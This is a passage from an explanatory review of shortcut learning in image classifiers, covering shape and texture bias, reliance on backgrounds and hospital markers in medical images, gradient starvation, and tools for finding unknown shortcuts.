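Training on edge drawings quadrupled the number of shape answers, but accuracy on damaged images fell by almost three points. Training on the blended images gave the best accuracy on damaged images but only 22 shape answers. Every network trained with style transfer did better on damaged images than the two trained without it. Taking styles from other photographs worked nearly as well as taking them from paintings.

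Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylisation helps because it is a strong form of *augmentation* (altering training images to make them more varied), and that the preference for shape is a by-product. They found the same pattern with 200 classes and with deeper networks, including ResNet-50.

The comparison is uneven because the edge drawings and repainted photographs had different weights in the loss. In the second stage, the edge drawings counted for only a hundredth as much as the photographs, because a higher weight reduced accuracy on clean images. Repainted photographs had full weight. The drawings might have helped more against damage if they had counted for more. But even at the low weight, the network trained on them preferred shape and still handled damaged images badly, so a preference for shape is not enough to make a network reliable on damaged images.

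A further experiment by Mummadi and colleagues suggests that a network trained only on photographs already has many of the features it needs, but gives them little weight. They froze the network's filters and retrained only the scale and offset of its normalisation layers, on one kind of damage at a time. Accuracy rose from 61.3% to 82.7% on speckle noise and from 43.0% to 77.3% on blur. Retraining the same few parameters on repainted images raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 on a larger set of 400 cue-conflict images. This isn't a practical remedy, because it requires knowing the damage in advance.

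### Augmentation matters more than architecture

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) similarly found that a ResNet-50 contained information about shape, although it mostly classified cue-conflict images by texture. They trained simple classifiers on the frozen network's activations to name either the shape or the texture in these images. Using activations from the last convolutional layer, the classifiers identified the shape 66.2% of the time and the texture 80.9%, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

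One possible cause of the preference for texture is random cropping, a standard augmentation that trains the network on pieces of each photograph, sometimes as small as 8% of its area. A small crop can cut off most of an animal's outline but still show plenty of fur. Replacing random crops with central ones raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4% but lowered its ImageNet accuracy by six points.

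Other augmentations added to the effect. Each row below includes all the changes above it, and the last column shows accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings of the ImageNet classes.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | Sketch accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
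| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| More frequent augmentation | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

Hermann and colleagues could therefore make a network prefer shape without using any paintings. However, most of the improvement on sketches came from colour distortion, which did not lower accuracy on photographs. The last two steps raised shape bias by another 13.5 points but lowered accuracy on photographs and, slightly, on sketches.

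Architecture made less difference. A ResNet-50 with attention in place of convolution had a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the ordinary version. Three networks modelled on the primate visual system ranged from 14.9% to 36.7%. The training task mattered somewhat more. SimCLR, which learns without labels by matching altered copies of the same image, reached 37.0%. But a network trained on labelled images with the same alterations reached 40.4%, so the alterations seem to explain SimCLR's advantage over ordinary training.

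### Does shape bias predict performance?

Across 16 architectures with the same training settings, Hermann and colleagues found that networks with more shape bias were also more accurate on ImageNet. But in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training, and found that those with more shape bias were consistently less accurate on ordinary test images. The two results are compatible. A better architecture may extract more of every cue, including shape, while training that discourages texture takes away a cue that works well on ImageNet.

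Gavrikov and Keuper also tested networks on damaged or unusually difficult photographs, on drawings and other artistic versions of objects, and on adversarial attacks. Networks trained against such attacks performed best at intermediate levels of shape bias. Among the other networks, shape bias was moderately linked to recognising artistic versions but had no significant link to resisting damage or attacks. One of the artistic test sets was Stylized-ImageNet, which some of the networks had trained on, giving them an advantage.

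More training data did not guarantee a preference for shape. A ResNet-50 trained on an additional 100 million images generally performed better than the standard one but had the same shape bias, 0.21. As Gavrikov and Keuper acknowledge, such correlations cannot establish cause. Their results show that shape bias alone is not a sufficient guide to overall reliability, but it could still help in combination with something else.

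In *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024) also found that the type of test matters. They trained ResNet-50s on 100 ImageNet classes, using one of 39 augmentations for each network, and tested them on 17 sets of altered images. Networks with more shape bias usually did better on changes of style, such as sketches and silhouettes, and worse on noise, blur and similar damage. The advantage on style changes follows partly from the design, because one of the five style sets consists of the same cue-conflict images they used to measure shape bias.

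The evidence that shape helps comes mainly from experiments that change image style. *Frustratingly Simple Domain Generalization via Image Stylization* (2020) compared a network without augmentation, one with basic augmentation, and one that also trained on stylised images. Shape bias and performance on unfamiliar kinds of image rose together. However, the comparison changes both shape bias and the variety of the training images, and Mummadi and colleagues set out to separate the two.

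### Training with a label for each cue

A network trained only for shape may ignore texture even when texture would help. Li and colleagues give the example of a fur coat, which their shape-trained network classified as a poncho and their texture-trained network as an Egyptian cat. They developed a training method that rewards a network for using both cues.

Like the cue-conflict test, the method combines the shape of one photograph with the texture of another. The difference is that the training image gets a mixed label:

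label = γ × (label of the shape) + (1 − γ) × (label of the texture)

Li and colleagues set γ to 0.8, so a chimpanzee with a lemon's texture counts as 80% chimpanzee and 20% lemon. On these images, the network learns to use only shape if γ is 1 and only texture if γ is 0. The network also trains on ordinary photographs, with separate normalisation layers for the two kinds of image so that the statistics of one do not affect the other.

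Mixed labels raised ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76.4% to 76.9%, while labels for shape alone lowered it to 76.2%. For ResNet-152, mixed labels raised accuracy from 78.6% to 79.8%, compared with 79.1% from doubling the length of ordinary training. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch rose from 23.8% to 28.4% with mixed labels and to 27.9% with shape labels. On a set of photographs of materials, mixed labels raised accuracy from 74.6% to 75.8%, whereas shape labels lowered it to 73.3%.

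On ImageNet-C, the method clearly improved ResNet-50, reducing its corruption error from 75.0 to 67.5. But Li and colleagues also list an error of 53.6 for DeepAugment and AugMix, two augmentation methods that distort photographs in many ways without teaching the network to separate shape from texture. Varied training images again seem to matter more for resistance to corruption than the balance between shape and texture.

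### Recent layers, losses and teachers

Newer methods try to encourage the use of shape without repainting a whole training set, some by changing the network's layers. Mummadi and colleagues had used one such change, style randomisation, in their networks trained on edge drawings. It replaces the mean and spread of each feature map with random values during training, because these statistics carry much of an image's style. On the 400 cue-conflict images, it raised the number of shape answers from 155 to 193 for the network trained on edge drawings, and from 63 to 86 for one trained on photographs.

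Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, proposed a change that requires much less training. They widened the windows of the max-pooling layers in a trained ResNeXt-50 network. With a *dilation* of 2, a window keeps the same number of values but skips every other position, so a 3×3 window covers a 5×5 area. The filters stay frozen, and only the final classification layer needs training. The researchers compared this with an existing network that has dilated convolutional layers and was trained on ImageNet with that dilation in place.

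| Small dataset | Ordinary network | Dilated max pooling | Dilated convolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 54.5% | 53.6% | 57.6% |
| Silhouettes | 92.9% | 93.4% | 95.0% |
| Anime faces | 70.8% | 69.2% | 75.1% |
| Traffic signs | 84.7% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| Textures | 46.6% | 42.9% | 46.8% |
| Dog breeds | 71.5% | 58.7% | 45.0% |

Dilated max pooling improved accuracy on only two of the six datasets, correctly classifying about 7 more of 1,400 silhouettes and 16 more of 953 traffic signs. It lost 12.8 points on dog breeds. Dilated convolution lost 26.5 points on dog breeds but did better than the ordinary network on the other five datasets.

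Sawada and colleagues recommend dilation for datasets that contain little texture. To measure texture, they smooth each image while keeping its strong edges, then compare the result with the original. They recommend dilation when the average similarity is above 0.8. But accuracy fell on sketches, which scored 0.999, and on anime faces, which scored 0.821. The rule is better at identifying datasets where dilated convolution helps than datasets where dilated max pooling helps. The researchers also inferred the shift towards shape from these accuracies, without a cue-conflict test. Some of the losses may occur because the frozen filters receive inputs unlike those they were trained on.

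Other methods add a term to the loss. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests two such terms on a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10. The first passes the normal input and a blurred copy through each of the first three convolutional layers and penalises differences between the outputs, to discourage features that depend on fine detail. The second, a *contrastive* loss, pulls together the network's internal descriptions of images from the same class and pushes apart those from different classes.

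On images with 19 kinds of damage, average accuracy rose from 68.3% to 68.6% with the blur penalty and to 69.1% with the contrastive loss. The blur penalty helped most on blurred images, raising accuracy from 70.9% to 72.8%, but it lowered accuracy on noisy images from 51.5% to 49.6%, almost entirely because of a 7.5-point drop on impulse noise. A competing design that imitates inhibition between nerve cells reached 70.3% overall and 65.5% on noise.

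Ranabhat and colleagues did not measure whether either loss made the network prefer shape. They acknowledge that the contrastive loss could also reward the network for using backgrounds, since images of the same class often share those too.

The method in *The Shape of Events* borrows its preference from another kind of camera. An event camera records only changes in brightness at each pixel, so edges register more reliably than surfaces. Kihara and colleagues used a ResNet-34 trained on event-camera recordings of ImageNet pictures as a teacher for a second ResNet-34, which sees the ordinary photographs. The second network learns from the correct labels and also tries to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each class:

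loss = 0.8 × (error against the label) + 1.8 × (distance from the teacher's probabilities)

The student's shape bias rose from 0.21 to 0.38, and its accuracy on sketches rose by 4.4 points. Its ImageNet accuracy fell from 73.9% to 69.7%, perhaps because the teacher classified only 48.4% of the event recordings correctly. The student also became more sensitive to damage that breaks up edges, such as heavy pixelation.

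Kihara and colleagues tested whether the learned features were useful elsewhere by freezing the network and training a new final layer on each of 19 other datasets. Average accuracy was 1.6 points higher than with the ordinary network. A teacher trained on edge drawings produced a gain of only 0.2 points, so the benefit does not come from edges alone. A network trained on both photographs and Stylized-ImageNet did worse than the ordinary one on 12 of the 19 datasets, and 0.9 points worse on average. By contrast, Geirhos and colleagues reported an improvement in object detection, but they trained their networks further on the detection images, which allowed the features to adapt.

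A longer, more modern training recipe for both networks left the student still 1.3 points ahead on the other datasets, but widened the gap in ImageNet accuracy to about five points. The benefits also seemed to shrink in larger networks.

### When shape is the wrong cue

Training a network to rely more on shape can make it worse at telling dog breeds apart, because many breeds have similar outlines and differ in their coats. The same can happen in medicine. Lucieri, Schmeisser and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Shape-Bias of Deep Learning for Dermoscopic Skin Lesion Classification*, studied networks that classify magnified photographs of moles and other skin lesions. The most useful features varied between image collections, and the task depended on complex combinations of features rather than on shape alone.

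A remedy that works on ImageNet may therefore remove evidence that a skin classifier needs. Colour distortion was the most efficient step in Hermann and colleagues' experiments, but it is an obvious risk here because Burgert and colleagues found that networks for skin images depend heavily on colour. Lucieri and colleagues also found that individual features could be decoded from networks that did not use them separately to classify lesions.

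## How much do networks rely on backgrounds and markers, and why does training choose them?

Unlike the texture of an elephant's skin, backgrounds and markers are not part of the object being classified. Examples are the lake behind a bird and a metal letter in the corner of an X-ray, which has no bearing on the patient's lungs. Researchers can change these cues without altering the object, so their effect is easier to measure than that of shape or texture.

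### Swapping the backgrounds of photographs

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, grouped many of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird and insect, to make ImageNet-9, which has 450 test photographs per class. They cut out the object in each photograph and pasted it onto the background of another photograph, from either the same class or a random one. They also made a background-only version, in which a repeated strip of scenery covers the object.

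| Test images | ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet | ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Background from the same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The ImageNet network's accuracy fell 19.9 points when objects were pasted onto random backgrounds. It fell 13.9 points even when the new background came from the object's own class, partly because cutting and pasting leaves rough edges. Xiao and colleagues therefore measure reliance on backgrounds by the difference between the two drops, which is 6.0 points for this network and 14.3 for the one trained on nine classes. Across the architectures they tested, the difference was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 after training on the nine classes.

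These figures may be too low because the classes are so broad. "Bird" covers 52 ImageNet classes, so a duck may be pasted onto a woodland background from a photo of another kind of bird. The network then loses a helpful background, but any resulting drop in accuracy is counted as a side effect of pasting rather than reliance on the background.

It is unclear why networks trained on all of ImageNet rely less on backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues suspected that narrow classes force a network to rely on the object, since two breeds of dog, for example, appear in the same gardens. But training on 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones reduced the difference by only 2.3 points, and adding photographs hardly reduced it.

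Networks trained only on backgrounds classified 40% to 50% of the original photographs correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Some of that accuracy comes from the covered area, which reveals the size of the object, rather than from the scenery. A network trained on objects against black, with no scenery, still scored about 23% on the background-only images.

For 87.5% of objects, Xiao and colleagues could find a background that caused the network to predict the background's class. This is a worst case, because they searched many backgrounds for each object. Perhaps more telling, a single insect background caused a network to classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects. Xiao and colleagues also estimate that networks trained on the original nine-class photographs need the background to classify about 35% of images correctly. They counted an image if the network classified the original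 correctly but failed when the object was on a random background. This estimate is probably too high, because some of those failures must come from rough edges or a misleading new background.

More accurate networks were better at classifying backgrounds alone, but their accuracy on objects with random backgrounds rose faster. Reliance on the background also depended on the training images. A network trained on objects with random backgrounds scored only 15% on background-only images. It was 17.3 percentage points more accurate on random backgrounds than a network trained on the original photographs, but did worse on the originals. The architecture therefore does not force a network to use the background.

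Some tests use neutral backgrounds instead of natural ones. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) uses three as controls: black, white, and random noise in which coarse patterns are stronger than fine ones, as in natural images.

### Animals at unfamiliar cameras

Camera traps make it possible to test how much networks rely on backgrounds without cutting and pasting images. Biologists fix these cameras in place in the wild, where heat or motion triggers them, so the background hardly changes from one picture to the next. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) selected 57,868 pictures from 20 such cameras in the American Southwest. They trained an Inception-v3 network to recognise 15 kinds of animal in pictures from ten of the cameras, then tested it on pictures those cameras had taken on other days and on pictures from nine cameras not used in training.

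| Pictures | Error, familiar cameras | Error, new cameras | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% | 22.0 points |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% | 11.4 points |

Cropping the pictures removes most of the scenery and halved the difference. This suggests that the background matters, though cropping also makes the animal larger, which could help by itself. Even with cropped pictures, the error more than doubled at new cameras, so the background can't be the whole explanation. The cameras also differ in lighting and angle, and some use infrared at night while others use a white flash. The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so Beery and colleagues think it probably doesn't explain the loss.

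More pictures from the same cameras helped little. Accuracy at new cameras rose from 80.6% with a quarter of the cropped training pictures to 83.4% with all of them. Finding an animal transferred to new cameras much better than naming it. The average precision of two detectors fell from about 77% at familiar cameras to about 71% at new ones, and the gap nearly closed when Beery and colleagues used the most confident detection from each burst of pictures.

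### When a background is valid evidence

The mix of species differs from one camera to another, so a familiar hillside is evidence about which animal is standing on it. A biologist who will only ever work with the same ten cameras might want the network to use that evidence, but it is worthless at an eleventh camera. Whether the background is a shortcut therefore depends partly on where the network will be used.

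Xiao and colleagues point out that people use context too, and may need it when an object is blurred or distorted. But a network that relies on context will do worst on objects in unusual settings, which may be the sightings that matter most. Beery and colleagues gave a commercial recognition service a photograph of a cow in an alpine pasture, and it returned "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal.

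### Pneumonia and the hospital of origin

In medical images, using the surroundings is rarely justified. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a convolutional network on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The labels, taken from radiologists' reports, indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. Most of the Mount Sinai patients were too ill to travel to the radiology department, and the labelling there also counted cases where the radiologist had only raised the possibility of pneumonia.

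The researchers measured performance by the AUC, which is the probability that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third source, an Indiana hospital network.

The difference between the hospitals inflated the network's combined AUC of 0.931. Its AUC was only 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 among NIH patients. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient has an AUC of 0.861. The lower AUC in Indiana therefore doesn't show that the network was worse at reading X-rays from there.

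This rule does so well because about 91% of the pneumonia cases were at Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other patients were at NIH. Given one random patient from each group, the rule ranks them correctly 73% of the time (0.91 × 0.80) and wrongly 2% of the time. In the remaining 25% of pairs, both patients come from the same hospital, so the rule does no better than chance. Counting half of those pairs as correct brings the total to about 86%.

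Zech and colleagues trained a second network to name the hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. Its attribution maps were brightest in the corners, and in some images they highlighted a metal token that technicians place next to the patient to mark left or right. But covering the token would not have hidden the hospital. The maps divide each image into 49 cells, and on average 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% probability. Scanners and image-processing software probably leave subtle traces throughout the image.

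These maps explain the network that identifies hospitals, so they show that the pneumonia network could have used the hospital as a shortcut, but not that it did. Zech and colleagues tested whether it did by varying how well the hospital predicts pneumonia. They assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% in every group, and trained a network on each.

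| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital did not predict pneumonia, the network did equally well on data from the training hospitals and from Indiana. The better the hospital predicted pneumonia, the higher the AUC at the training hospitals, while the AUC in Indiana was lower in all four unbalanced groups. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut. The evidence that the shortcut made them worse at recognising pneumonia itself is weaker, because the Indiana set had only 39 cases and the 95% confidence interval for the AUC of 0.641 (0.552 to 0.730) overlaps with the interval for the balanced group.

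Using data from a single hospital does not remove the problem. A network distinguished Mount Sinai's emergency patients from its ward patients without error in 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and their rates of pneumonia were 32.8% and 41.1%.

### COVID-19 X-rays from separate sources

In 2020, many researchers trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They often took all the positive images from one collection and all the negative ones from another, so anything that distinguished the collections predicted the disease perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) recreated these networks to see what they had learned. Its first dataset combined 408 positive X-rays, mostly from figures in scientific papers and from websites, with more than 112,000 negative ones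 from the NIH. The second took both kinds from the Valencia region of Spain, but still from separate collections.

The networks did well on new images from the dataset they had trained on but lost about half their performance on the other dataset. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did badly elsewhere, though DeGrave and colleagues had expected that data to be safer because it came from one region. Simpler networks had the same problem. So did networks tested only on COVID-19 cases in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, which rules out the explanation that the disease was just harder to see in the test images.

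Attribution maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the left and right markers, arrows added for publication, the edges of the image, and the diaphragm. To see what else the networks might be using, DeGrave and colleagues trained two image generators, one to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and the other to do the reverse. The generators made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The classifiers' predictions usually changed for the altered images.

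Because the generators learned the differences between the collections without using the classifiers, and changed many things at once, DeGrave and colleagues also tested the effect of swapping only the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's odds as much, and only four raised the negative image's odds more. In another test, they moved a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where shoulders tended to be in the positive collection, and the odds rose by a factor of about 700. These factors come from individual images, so they do not describe a typical effect, but they show that irrelevant details could overturn a diagnosis.

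A test at another hospital can also miss shortcuts. The networks could learn to recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam entered the body from the front or the back, and both abilities carried over to the other dataset. If either feature is related to COVID-19 in both places, a network can use it and still pass the external test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the remaining half depended on such shortcuts.

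Janizek told Physics World (*Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*) that changing the architecture had a limited effect and changing the data a very sizeable one. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a later comparison of datasets, supports this. It used networks that each check for one kind of shortcut. Image sharpness and contrast both revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early public collection by computer scientists, but neither did in three collections put together by medical professionals. DeGrave and colleagues had found other shortcuts in one of those three, from Valencia, after combining positive and negative images from different collections, so passing such a check does not rule out every shortcut.

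### Surgical ink next to a mole

Dermatologists often mark suspicious moles with violet ink before removing them. Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested whether this ink affects a convolutional network that was already on the European market as a medical device. They photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas without ink and then with it. They also cropped the marked pictures to remove the ink.

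| Pictures | Melanomas detected | Harmless moles classified correctly | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| Ink next to the mole | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 |

The ink raised the number of false alarms from 17 to 58. The moles were the same in both sets, so the comparison is close to an ideal controlled experiment. Gradient maps also linked the false alarms to the blue markings. Winkler and colleagues suggest that the training set may have contained more ink next to melanomas than next to harmless moles.

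The AUC fell much less than the accuracy on harmless moles. The AUC depends only on how patients rank, so if ink raises every score by a similar amount, the ranking stays nearly the same while many harmless moles cross the threshold for an alarm. A study that reported only the AUC could have missed most of the drop in accuracy.

The network also gave fewer false alarms on cropped pictures than on pictures that had never had any ink, 3 instead of 17. Either something else in the surrounding skin misled the network, or a larger view of the mole helped.

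### Whether the problem persists

Recent work treats these shortcuts as a current problem. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) cites shortcut learning as a major reason a review found so few clinically usable models a year into the pandemic, and adds that more data does not necessarily help. Delzer and Bender (2026) describe Clever Hans predictors as common in medical tasks. Their examples include networks that detected cancer from a particular laboratory's staining habits. *WildIng* (2026) presents a model meant to cope with changes of region, and tests it on camera-trap pictures from the Serengeti and the American Southwest.

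However, much of this work builds on the older demonstrations. Delzer and Bender cite the pneumonia study, and WildIng uses the pictures that Beery and colleagues published in 2018. This work is stronger evidence for the claim that nobody has found a general solution than for the claim that the newest networks lose as much accuracy as those of 2018.

### Why training favours the easy cue

In a chest X-ray, the hospital's token and the patient's lungs can both predict pneumonia, and the loss function does not distinguish between them. One explanation for why networks rely on markers and backgrounds is simplicity bias, which in its extreme form makes a network ignore every cue except the simplest.

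*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah et al., 2020) demonstrated this with artificial data in which simplicity could be defined exactly. In one dataset, a single threshold on one input is enough to separate the two classes. In each of the other inputs, the classes alternate in five bands, so a classifier needs several thresholds. After training the networks, Shah and colleagues scrambled one kind of input at a time. Scrambling the simple input reduced the AUC to 0.5, no better than chance. Scrambling all the complex inputs at once left it at 1.0, so the networks had not used them at all. This was true of fully connected, convolutional and sequential networks, and adding further complex inputs did not change it.

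Real photographs give less extreme results. The ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet still classified 76.3% of objects correctly on random backgrounds, so it had clearly learned something about the objects. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers had shown the extreme form of simplicity bias on partly synthetic datasets, because features are hard to define in natural images. They define the bias rigorously and prove that it occurs, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

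### How an easy cue starves a hard one

*Gradient starvation* is a mechanism that could produce simplicity bias, the preference of networks for simple features. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases in which the most frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

Suppose a network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds using two cues. The background is easy to detect but points to the right class in only 95% of the training images. The bird itself always points to the right class, but it is hard to detect. To represent this, let the background reach the classifier with a strength of 1 and the bird with a strength of 0.1. Training increases the weight of a cue in proportion to the gradient, whose size, with the usual loss function, is

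gradient = strength × (share of images where the cue is right × e₁ − share where it is wrong × e₂)

e₁ is the probability the network gives to the wrong class when the cue is right, and e₂ is the same probability when the cue is wrong. An image the network already classifies with confidence therefore contributes almost nothing, whichever cue produced that confidence.

At the start, the network gives each class a probability of 0.5. The gradient for the background is 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the gradient for the bird is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the background's weight grows nine times as fast as the bird's. The next table shows how the gradients change as the network learns the background, ignoring the little it learns about the bird.

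| Stage | Error probability, matching background | Error probability, other images | Gradient for background | Gradient for bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Background partly learned | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.021 |
| Background fully learned | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0095 |
| Exceptions memorised | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.005 |

In the third row, the network is 95% confident in the class that usually goes with the background, which is the best it can do from the background alone. The gradient for the bird is now 0.1 × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.0095, less than a fifth of what it was. The bird is still as good a cue as before, but the network now classifies most images correctly without it. Half of the remaining gradient comes from the 5% of images in which the background points to the wrong class.

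Left alone, those exceptions would eventually make this simple model rely on the bird. But a large network can also memorise them, using details that occur in no other picture. In the last row, the network is assumed to have done this and to be 95% confident in the right answer for every image. The gradient for the bird has fallen to a tenth of its original size. The gradient for the background, which had reached zero, is positive again because the exceptions no longer cancel out the effect of the other images. Real networks can follow a similar course. The Waterbirds network of Sagawa and colleagues learned the background first and eventually classified all 56 waterbirds on land in its training set correctly, but did poorly on new ones.

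Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, observed starvation in a small network with 500 hidden units, trained to separate two classes of points on a plane. In one arrangement, no straight line could separate the classes, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Training for longer did not restore the curved boundary, nor did a different optimiser, a different architecture, or standard methods against overfitting such as dropout, which switches off random units during training.

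### Predictive cues and available cues

The example also shows that a cue must be both easy to learn and highly predictive to starve another cue of gradient. A background that was right in only 60% of images would still start with a gradient of 0.1, twice that of the bird. But the network could never become more than 60% confident from it, so the average error probability would stay at 0.48 and the bird's gradient would hardly shrink. A cue that is right in a share p of images leaves an average error probability of 2p(1 − p), which is 0.48 for 60%, 0.095 for 95% and zero for 100%. The early COVID-19 datasets were examples of the last case, since the source of an X-ray always revealed the label and there were no exceptions from which the network could learn anything else.

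*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) calls the first of these properties *predictivity* and the second, how easily a network can pick up the cue, *availability*. It tests their effects using generated data in which each can vary without the other. Both the experiments and the theory indicate that networks may prefer a more available cue to a more predictive one. A background's size, colour and fineness of pattern all affected how readily networks used it as a shortcut. This fits the medical cases, in which a bright token or a patch of violet ink is far easier to detect than a faint shadow on a lung.

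Zech and colleagues changed the hospitals' rates of pneumonia but left each hospital's X-rays looking as distinctive as before, so in effect they varied only how well an X-ray's hospital predicted the label. Xiao and colleagues did something similar by training on random backgrounds. In both cases, the networks largely stopped relying on the cue once it no longer predicted the label.

A cue is thus a shortcut only in comparison with another cue. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed formal definition of a shortcut, and proposes one that compares two features. For a dataset of coloured digits that can be sorted by either colour or digit, it defines the network's bias as half the difference between its scores for the two.

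Making the shortcut useless does not remove every effect of simplicity bias. This bias often helps networks generalise, but it can also harm some groups. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that this harm can occur even when the groups are equally large and there is no obvious shortcut, because one group is more complex for the network than another.

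## How are unknown shortcuts found, and can the tools be trusted?

Researchers have to suspect a shortcut before they can test for it by swapping a background or covering a hospital's token. Explanation methods can prompt that suspicion by showing something odd in how a model reaches its answers. They have done so in several well-known cases, but the two most famous, the copyright tag on horse photographs and the wolves in snow, did not involve an ordinary convolutional network. Later tests showed that some of these methods produce convincing pictures regardless of what the network has learned.

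### Clues from single explanations

Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, generated pictures of what a Google network associated with various classes. Their method was like that of Simonyan and colleagues, but it started from random noise and kept neighbouring pixels similar. The pictures for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. The researchers suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it, but they reported no test of this. It is therefore unclear whether the network would have missed a dumbbell lying on the floor or detected one in a photograph of a bare arm.

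In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately biased the wolf classifier to see whether people would notice. They picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, and it used features from an early layer of a trained network. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

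The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers, which were wrong only for a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. They then saw the same photographs with explanations from LIME, a method that hides different parts of an image, records how the output changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a cue it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the background.

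The explanations clearly helped, but the test was easy because the shortcut was visible and nearly half of the students had already guessed it from the two mistakes. The study also had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations.

### Sorting thousands of attribution maps

Nobody can look carefully at an attribution map for every image in a large dataset. Spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, sorts the maps into groups so that a person needs to inspect only a few from each. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced the method, which works on one class at a time:

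1. Compute an attribution map for every image, using layer-wise relevance propagation.
2. Shrink each map to a small grid, such as 20×20, by adding up the values in each cell.
3. Link each map to the few maps that are most similar to it.
4. Write the links as a matrix and compute its eigenvectors, keeping those with the smallest eigenvalues.
5. Use the eigenvectors to divide the maps into groups.
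6. Look at examples from each group and decide whether the model is using a valid cue.

The fourth step works because the eigenvalues indicate how many groups there are. Let W be a table with a 1 for every pair of linked maps and a 0 for every other pair, and let D be a table with each map's number of links on the diagonal. The matrix is then

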